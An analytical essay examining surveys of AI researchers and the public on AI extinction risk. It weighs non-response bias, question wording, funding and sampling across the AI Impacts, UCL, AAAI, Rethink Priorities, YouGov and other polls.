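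That worst case is unlikely, and the 2023 survey provides a better check. In that survey, 661 people answered the question about control, few respondents dropped out, and the median was again 10%, so the small number of answers in 2022 was not a serious flaw. A bigger problem is that more than 3,500 other researchers in 2022, and about 17,000 in 2023, did not reply.

### Why some researchers declined

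In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to take part in its survey. He declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on careful risk analysis. He also objected to questions that required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at every task, arguing that almost any answer could support alarming conclusions.

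Dietterich's refusal shows how a question's wording can affect who answers it. If researchers who stay away because they find the questions alarmist also think extinction unlikely, the remaining sample will be more worried than the profession. His point about the assumption that HLMI will exist also matters for anyone quoting the results. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 10% chance that it will turn out extremely badly. The survey records 10%, although this researcher's overall probability of such an outcome is 2%. Respondents could not skip this question, so anyone who rejected the premise had to accept it or leave the survey. However, the separate questions about extinction did not include the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

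Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Dietterich's reason for declining is more worrying than Mitchell's because it is directly related to the subject of the survey.

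Mitchell also criticised the choice of whom to invite. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, none of which specialises in AI ethics. She named two that do, the conferences FAccT and AIES. Even if everyone invited had responded, the survey would have missed researchers who publish only at those two conferences, and company researchers who publish nothing. In reports of this survey, "AI researchers" means recent authors at those six venues.

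In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people quickly say why they were declining to take part, but only 12 out of tens of thousands of people used it. Two of the 12 said that one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, namely support for slowing AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are too few to establish how often people decline because of their opinions. AI Impacts says the poll suggests that opinion could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, but considers so high a share unlikely.

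### The organisers' funding

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Several funders of AI Impacts, including Open Philanthropy, promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. According to Scientific American, some researchers suspect that these links influenced the questions about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that some people in the field think the focus on extinction takes attention away from other issues.

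Katja Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the FAQ, she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to funders to create it.

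This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts adjusts its survey to get alarming numbers. It is less effective against the milder charge that funders interested in extinction support surveys with questions about extinction. Grace does not really dispute the milder charge, but argues that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. The funding therefore helps explain why the questions exist, but it is poor evidence about whether the answers are too high, which depends on who replied.

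### Payments and a vague invitation

AI Impacts tested payment before the main 2023 survey by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes to complete the survey. Payment should encourage people with no interest in the subject to take part, although $50 may mean little to a well-paid senior researcher.

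The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This made it harder, but not impossible, for people to accept or decline because of their opinions about extinction. The email named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had been widely publicised. Dietterich evidently knew what to expect, since he said the questions took the same perspective "as in previous years".

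Grace doubts that many people recognised the organisers. In 2022 she tried invitations with various affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination of logos had a first-round response rate of 8% or 9%, and no affiliation had an effect that looked larger than chance. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the email. She also points out that AI Impacts was almost unknown in 2016, and that year's survey produced the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome.

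Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 left because they found the subject absurd, they would make up less than 3% of the people AI Impacts contacted. Most of the potential bias comes from people who never opened the survey.

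AI Impacts also argues that its 15% response rate is normal or better, though a typical response rate does not rule out bias. An older analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but based on that analysis, AI Impacts expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes as similar in size and recruitment, had a 4% response rate.

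### Comparing those who replied with those who didn't

Grace and colleagues looked up and compared public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not.

| Group | Participation in 2023 |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
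| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher |

The figure for highly cited authors supports Mitchell's suspicion about junior people, but it hardly affects the result about extremely bad outcomes. Among all participants, 57.8% gave such an outcome of HLMI a probability of at least 5%, compared with 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations. If 30% of the invited researchers had that many citations, giving them that share of the sample would raise the overall result by only about 0.1 percentage points. Correcting Asia's share of the sample would also raise the result, if anything, because respondents who took their first degree there had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

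These comparisons cannot detect differences of opinion within a group between people who replied and people who did not. Highly cited authors who replied may be more worried than those who, like Dietterich, did not. A correction based on citations would give more weight to those who replied and still leave out the opinions of those who did not.

AI Impacts also argues that if worried researchers had been especially likely to take the survey, removing them should lower the median estimate of the risk. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal".

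This is strong evidence that the 5% median is not due to enthusiasts. But removing enthusiasts from the sample does not correct for the absence of sceptics who refused to take part.

One of the tables that Grace and colleagues publish probably has two figures transposed. It shows that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. A gap that large would seem to undermine the argument, because even a moderate excess of interested researchers would raise the overall figure considerably. But the 71% can't be right, because another table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought a lot. The first table also has 41% of them giving more than 10% to an extremely good outcome, for which their median was 15%. Exchanging the 71% and the 41% would remove both contradictions and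 reduce the contrast on extremely bad outcomes to 41% against 34%.

### How much the missing answers could change

It is possible to calculate how far the non-respondents could move the result without assuming anything about their opinions. AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses in 2023 and received 2,778 replies, or about 14%. (The usual figure of 15% excludes the emails that bounced.) Among those who replied, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If *p*<sub>m</sub> is the unknown share of non-respondents who would have done so, the share *p* among everyone invited is

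$$p = 0.14 \times 0.578 + 0.86\,p_m = 0.081 + 0.86\,p_m.$$

The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, to 94%, if all of them would have. The range is 86 points wide because 86% did not respond. The margin of error on the 57.8%, which covers only chance, is about 2 points.

Neither extreme is believable. A more useful approach is to assume a possible true share and work out what the non-respondents would have to think for it to be correct.

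| True share giving at least 5% | Share needed among non-respondents | Gap between respondents and non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 49% | 9 points |
| One third | 29% | 28 points |
| One quarter | 20% | 38 points |
| One tenth | 2% | 56 points |

A gap of just over 9 points between respondents and non-respondents would remove the majority. The median would then fall below 5%, and the claim that the typical AI researcher sees at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome would no longer hold. Gaps of that size occur within the sample. Only 48.0% of respondents who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years gave 5% or more. If the non-respondents answered like this group, the true share would be 49.4%. There is no particular reason to think they would, and most other measures of seniority made less difference.

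The same gap looks smaller when expressed as response rates. If exactly half of the invited researchers would give at least 5%, the survey would still have produced 57.8% if about 16% of the more worried half and 12% of the less worried half had replied. The less worried would then have been 73% as likely to take part as the more worried, a smaller difference than Grace and colleagues found for women or for people in industry.

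The same test applies to the suggestion that 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. If all of them would have given less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share would be about 53%. AI Impacts describes the effect as small, but it removes five of the eight points by which the majority exceeds one half. If the figure were 16% instead of 10%, the majority would disappear.

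Non-response casts much less doubt on more modest claims. For the true share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance to be below a quarter, non-respondents would have to differ from respondents by 38 percentage points, far more than any difference between the seniority groups. Roughly 1,560 researchers did give that answer, whatever everyone else thinks. Grace says one purpose of the survey was to test the common assumption that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and the response rate hardly matters for that purpose.

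Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which went to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. About 20% took part. They divided their probabilities among the same five outcomes, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of both 2016 and 2022. A steady change in opinion therefore does not explain the difference. Different respondents might explain it, although a median can jump between round numbers when only a few people change their answers.

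Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect on the results. AI Impacts could also choose a few hundred non-respondents at random and keep contacting them until nearly all had answered. With 300 answers, the margin of error would be about 6 points, small enough to detect the 9-point gap that would overturn the majority.

### Smaller and more selective samples

A survey published in 2025 asked AI experts about arguments for and against AI safety. Its author emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, but people also qualified with one year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job. The margin of error on a share near 50% is about 9 points for the whole sample. It is wider for safety researchers, AI researchers and engineers taken separately, and the survey was partly meant to compare these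 groups. The overall percentages depend on how many people from each group the author invited and how many replied, so they don't describe the AI profession as a whole. The survey is better suited to its other purpose, finding out which arguments experts use and where they disagree.

The survey at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security deliberately sampled leaders and prominent thinkers from the communities concerned with AI safety and threats to human existence, and the organisers published results from 59 of them. These people are well informed about arguments that many machine-learning researchers have never studied. But they were there partly because they already believed the danger was serious, so a high estimate of risk from this group is not evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Their forecasts are also hard to compare with those from AI Impacts, because the summit survey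 set a threshold of 90% where AI Impacts asks about "every task". A difference between the forecasts could come from the people, the wording or the two and a quarter years between the surveys.

For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. Its stated aim was to learn what they, rather than researchers or the public, believe about AI. Respondents came from agencies such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and IST kept their answers confidential, which may have encouraged them to be frank. When asked about threats to US national security, 72% placed misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three. That answer is natural for people whose job is to watch adversaries, and a sample of machine-learning researchers might well rank the threats differently.

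IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. This figure depends on both how large respondents think the risk is and how much risk they would accept, so it does not mean that 61% consider a catastrophe likely. An official who sees a 1% chance and would tolerate only 0.5% counts towards the 61%, as does one who sees a 40% chance and would tolerate 20%.

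A survey's timing can also affect its results. IST collected its responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said that several cybersecurity incidents involving loss of control of advanced models happened after the survey closed, and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

Despite their limits, these surveys at least identify the kind of people they were meant to reach. A survey open to anyone who finds it on a website, like the Future of Life Institute's, has no list of invited people, so it has no response rate and nobody can calculate bounds for it.

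### Researchers who favour slowing or stopping AI

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Whether this result represents AI researchers as a whole depends on the survey's sponsor, recruitment and response rate. The answer options also matter, because "slowing or stopping" groups people who want somewhat slower development with people who want it to end.

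As a rough comparison, AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change would affect all projects equally. Stopping was not an option. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 30% chose "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2023, given how much more capable AI systems are now. But a difference of this size could also come from who responds. If 35% of researchers still wanted slower progress, and they were nearly twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey on the subject, they would make up half of the respondents.

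## Asking what worries people and asking how likely extinction is

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely extinction is, and the median answer has been 5% or 10%. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and only about 3% named an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. These results are compatible, because people can think a disaster possible without it being the first worry that comes to mind. Polls of the public show the same difference between the two kinds of question.

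### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language from arXiv, a website where researchers share papers. The papers, from January 2020 to February 2024, had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts invited, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI.

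The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment. The team's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Of those 7,595 people, 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers the 4,260 of them who had also ticked "yes" on the consent form. That is 4.3% of those invited, in line with the 4% that AI Impacts quotes. AI Impacts complained that the team had discarded a fifth of the completed surveys, but the consent rule seems to explain this. It also complained that the team reports no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. That complaint is harder to answer, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that there was probably some self-selection.

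The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team first tried topic-modelling software, which groups texts automatically, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three.

| Category (selected) | Share of answers |
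|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth. The worries were very varied, and even the largest category covered only about one answer in ten.

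### How the categories affect the result

With so many categories, most are bound to be small. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which they group together as worries about how people use AI. They could have made a similar group for the dangers of very capable AI. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12.0%, though the group's true share would be somewhat lower because some answers were probably in two of these categories.

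Not all of those answers were about catastrophe. The example given for "alignment and control" is high-stakes decisions made with AI whose alignment nobody has checked, which could include decisions on loan applications. But the 3.4% leaves out some answers that AI Impacts would count, because its extinction questions also cover permanent disempowerment, while the UCL team put "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category. Depending on which answers are counted, the share most worried about something like AI Impacts' scenario is between 3% and 12%.

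Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. She also found that few who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant, so "misuse" could refer to students cheating or to terrorists building a biological weapon.

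### Why 3% does not mean that 97% are unworried

Karanam answers the question in the article's title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support that broad conclusion, because its open question asked for only one worry. The same respondents also answered a closed question, in which they could tick as many possible negative impacts as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news. Only 8.8% of the open answers mentioned misinformation, so the absence of a risk from a researcher's open answer doesn't show that the researcher is unworried about it.

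In just 1.4% of the answers, people said that nothing about AI worried them. Another 542 people left the question blank, and some of them may also have had no worries. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

The share of people who name extinction as their main worry is a poor guide to the median probability they give it, and vice versa. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, everyone gives extinction a 5% chance but worries more about misinformation because they see it daily. The median probability is 5%, yet nobody names extinction as their main worry. In another group of 100, three researchers worry about extinction more than anything else and the other 97 consider it impossible, so 3% name it as their main worry and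 the median probability is zero.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which put both kinds of question to the same panel. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But when the experts chose their top three concerns, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns and twentieth for severity. The design may explain part of the mismatch, since experts rated only the risks they knew well but chose their concerns from the full list.

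The UCL and AI Impacts results are still in some tension. A 5% chance that everyone alive will die means 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who believed that figure, and worried about risks in proportion to their expected harm, would surely name extinction before fake news. Either most researchers don't worry in that way or their 5% is not a firm belief. Both are plausible. People often worry most about harms they can already see, and AI Impacts' main extinction question has no time limit, so the danger may seem remote. The UCL result is therefore a reason to be cautious about treating "5%" as a considered estimate, although it doesn't suggest that the real figure is zero.

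### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question partly because they object to surveys like AI Impacts'. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. They also cite research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed. Requiring a number hides this uncertainty and gives respondents no way to say that extinction is the wrong thing to ask about. Dietterich also objects, arguing in Scientific American that asking about the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

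Katja Grace of AI Impacts agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of one official.

The objection that numbers hide uncertainty is strongest for individuals, since someone torn between 1% and 30% has to write down a single figure. It is weaker for the profession as a whole, because AI Impacts publishes the spread of answers, which is wide. Answers to probability questions also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5%, compared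 with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they picked from ranges instead of typing a number.

Open questions have weaknesses too. "What one thing most worries you" presupposes that something does, and the answers may reflect what was in the news that summer. The UCL team also asked closed questions of a kind that encourages people to agree regardless of content. In one, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't, so the answers to the two kinds of question are at least connected.

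### Asking the public to name causes of extinction

The UCL team asked respondents about AI and let them name the danger themselves. Pollsters have also presented the public with a danger and recorded who mentioned AI without being prompted.

In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a US think tank, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers and people checked its work. After weighting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. The most common answer was climate change (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

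In 2023 the pollster YouGov gave British respondents a list of causes and let them choose up to three, and 17% chose AI, nearly twice as many as in the later survey. Two other differences should have lowered the YouGov figure. Most people chose only about two causes, whereas nearly everyone in the later survey named three, and the YouGov poll came a year earlier, when people had heard less about AI. The effect of the list was therefore probably larger than the gap between the two percentages. The list didn't raise the figure for every cause, since only 38% chose climate change from it.

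Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list would remove that fear.

Some evidence on the second explanation comes from the United States. In April 2023, 9% of Americans told Rethink Priorities (2023) that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what share of other Americans believed this, because people who hide an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the mean 18%. The higher guesses could reflect mild self-censorship, but respondents may simply have overestimated how common the belief was.

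The Existential Risk Observatory, a group interested in public awareness of these dangers, has asked Americans five times to name three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The answers "robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

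The sample is 300 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The margin of error is about 5 points for the 34% and 6 or 7 points for the difference between two surveys. The increase from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the latest jump probably isn't. Prolific users may also know more about AI than other Americans. The group considers its method rough and doesn't think the 34% means much on its own, but the upward trend is clear.

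Existential Risk Observatory describes anyone who names AI as "aware" of the risk. When it published the 24% result, readers objected that someone could be well aware of the risk and still think three others more likely. The group accepted this in principle but doubted that it mattered much, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. The British survey casts doubt on that reply, since nearly everyone in it named three causes, and climate change, nuclear war and pandemics could fill all three places. The group had also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk, so these numbers look like non-attitudes.

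### Agreeing with the 2023 statement on extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed it. When Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 Americans that June, an estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral.

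Acquiescence probably raised the 59%. Rethink Priorities also asked the same people whether they supported or opposed the statement, and the result was almost the same (58% supported it and 22% opposed it). This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because both questions present one claim and invite people to endorse it. Rethink Priorities also varied the order of the answers, which controls for a preference for the first option but not for a preference for saying yes. A proper test would show half the respondents the opposite claim, that reducing this risk should not be a global priority.

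If acquiescence had its average effect here, and ten points of the agreement came from people who would otherwise have disagreed, then without it 49% would have agreed and 36% would have disagreed. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents, but they would not have been a majority.

The statement is also easy to accept. It presupposes a risk of extinction, so a respondent who thinks the chance is tiny can still agree that someone should reduce it. It mentions no trade-offs, and "alongside" doesn't require respondents to put AI ahead of anything else.

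Respondents may have deferred to the signatories too. If they had heard that leading AI scientists endorsed the statement, disagreeing meant contradicting experts on their own subject. Rethink Priorities was aware of such pressure, and its April question on pausing AI research played down the number of prominent backers and mentioned opponents. Support was 51%, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polls. But these were separate polls, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Telling a random half of respondents who had signed the statement would measure the effect directly.

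The disagreement is no easier to interpret. For a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities sorted the explanations of 342 people who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and some who rejected the idea of extinction still wanted careful monitoring of AI. Some of these people might have agreed with a version without the comparison. However, people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and they may have come up with their written reasons afterward.

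### Belief without everyday worry

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents could be reporting how likely they thought the event was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt about it.

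Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately in its own April poll. The worry question was about daily life and covered any negative effects of AI, including those on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, while 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Respondents could choose only one cause, so the 4% does not prove that people ranked AI last, and it could have been a common second choice.

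Together with the CAIS poll and the open question, this gives six measures of American opinion from a period of about two months.

| What Americans were asked | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The single most likely cause of extinction, from a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Three possible causes of extinction, in their own words | Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 12% named AI |
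| How likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% said at least moderately likely |
| How much they worry about AI in daily life | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 28% said a fair amount or more |
| How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% said very or somewhat |
| Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 59% agreed |

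An advocate could cite any figure from 4% to 59% as the share of Americans who take the danger seriously. The lower figures mostly come from questions that ask respondents to weigh AI against other threats or that leave respondents to bring up AI themselves. The highest come from questions that describe the danger and ask for a reaction.

In June, Rethink Priorities also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. In the same poll, 68% said they worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. About half of adults gave a probability of 15% or more, so at least 18% must have given such an answer despite worrying little or not at all. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not grasp what their percentages imply, and that asking differently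 could produce quite different answers.

Concern is now higher on some measures. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

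AI still ranks low when people compare it with other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in their own survey of five countries, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found a similar gap within a single sample of 3,008 registered US voters. Of these voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, so voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than anyone else to make AI a top issue.

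Each voter could name only two issues, so someone who fears AI but is struggling to pay the rent may well leave AI out. "Don't care" is therefore too strong a description of that 25%. For the same reason, the UCL result does not mean that 97% of researchers are unworried.

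## The AAAI survey: a choice between two goals for AI research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 respondents about what they want their field to achieve, rather than what they predict will happen. In results published in March 2025, 77% put AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 23% chose. AGI is the industry's main ambition, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building it, lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded to develop it. The 77% did not necessarily reject that ambition, since a researcher who wants AGI could easily have given the majority answer.

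### Two goals that don't exclude each other

AAAI (2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take AI Impacts' survey. According to the sentence O'Donovan and colleagues quote from the report, the majority put systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI". That sentence summarises the result and may not match the wording respondents saw. Its two percentages add up to 100, so respondents probably had only two options, unless AAAI left out people who chose something else.

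Any system, including AGI, might have an acceptable risk-benefit profile. A cancer researcher would have similar trouble choosing between drugs with acceptable side effects and a cure for cancer. The two goals compete only if AGI is too dangerous to build, or if pursuing it directly makes people neglect the risks. Some respondents surely believe one of these, but the answers don't show how many.

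The majority answer is also hard to reject, since almost no one wants AI with unacceptable risks. "Acceptable" lets respondents apply their own standards, so someone who thinks today's chatbots are safe enough and someone who would ban them can both choose that answer. The word "direct" narrows the AGI answer, so a researcher who hopes that work on useful systems will eventually lead to AGI has a reason to choose the other one.

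Several common views have no answer of their own:

- AI research should pursue AGI and keep its risks acceptable at the same time.
- Researchers should build AGI only after someone has shown that it would be safe.
- The main goal should be something else, such as understanding how intelligence works.
- A field as varied as AI doesn't need a single goal.

If 23 of 100 researchers want AGI as soon as possible and the other 77 want it only with acceptable risks, the result is 77 to 23. The result would be the same if those 77 thought nobody should ever build AGI. The share of researchers who want AGI could therefore be anything from 23% to 100%, even if everyone answers honestly and understands the question.

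People who cite the survey have read more into it than this. In the forum post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, van der Weij took the 77% as a sign of "a significant lack of consensus on AGI as the primary goal". That is reasonable if "primary" means ahead of safety. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* quotes AAAI's own conclusion that researchers favour responsible development "rather than a race toward AGI". But a researcher could want to pursue AGI directly without racing, for example through a slow, international project with AGI as its declared aim.

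### How many people answered

AAAI let the 475 respondents choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, though news reports usually give 475 as the number of people behind each result. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on AI reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body).

Readers can sometimes work out the exact number of respondents from the published percentages. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58.75% of respondents named privacy as a pressing challenge, 49.38% named responsibility, and 71.88% favoured technical research as a way to make AI safer. These percentages match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. The figures on AI agents fit a group of 167.

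If about 160 people also answered the questions on AGI, the margin of error on the 77% is about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points for 475 people. Either margin is too small for chance to explain the majority. Self-selection matters more, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI may be unusually keen on it or unusually tired of it. AAAI warns about this bias in its chapter on embodied AI, where 74% of those who answered said the theme was at least somewhat relevant to their own research.

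The full sample is also skewed. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students, and more than half were in North America. AAAI's members may also differ from the researchers AI Impacts invited, many of whom publish at machine learning conferences.

### The survey's other questions about AGI

In the survey's most widely reported result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This question has a better format than the one about goals because it offers degrees of likelihood. Many researchers also hold the opposite view, so neither side is embarrassing to choose.

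The meaning of the 76% is still fairly loose. Someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea and will arrive within five years can give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is impossible. Respondents also had to decide how different a method must be before it stops being a "current approach". In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky quotes Francesca Rossi, the AAAI president who chaired the panel, as saying that "different people" mean "different things" by AGI. The 76% therefore measures doubt about one route to AGI, and is little evidence of whether AGI is near or desirable.

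Gizmodo reported that 76% of the 475 respondents said scaling "will not be sufficient". This wording changes "unlikely" to a flat denial, and the article probably gives the wrong number of respondents. The answers are from early 2025 at the latest, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Henry Kautz, a panel member, told Gizmodo that even AI researchers underestimate the best systems and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology.

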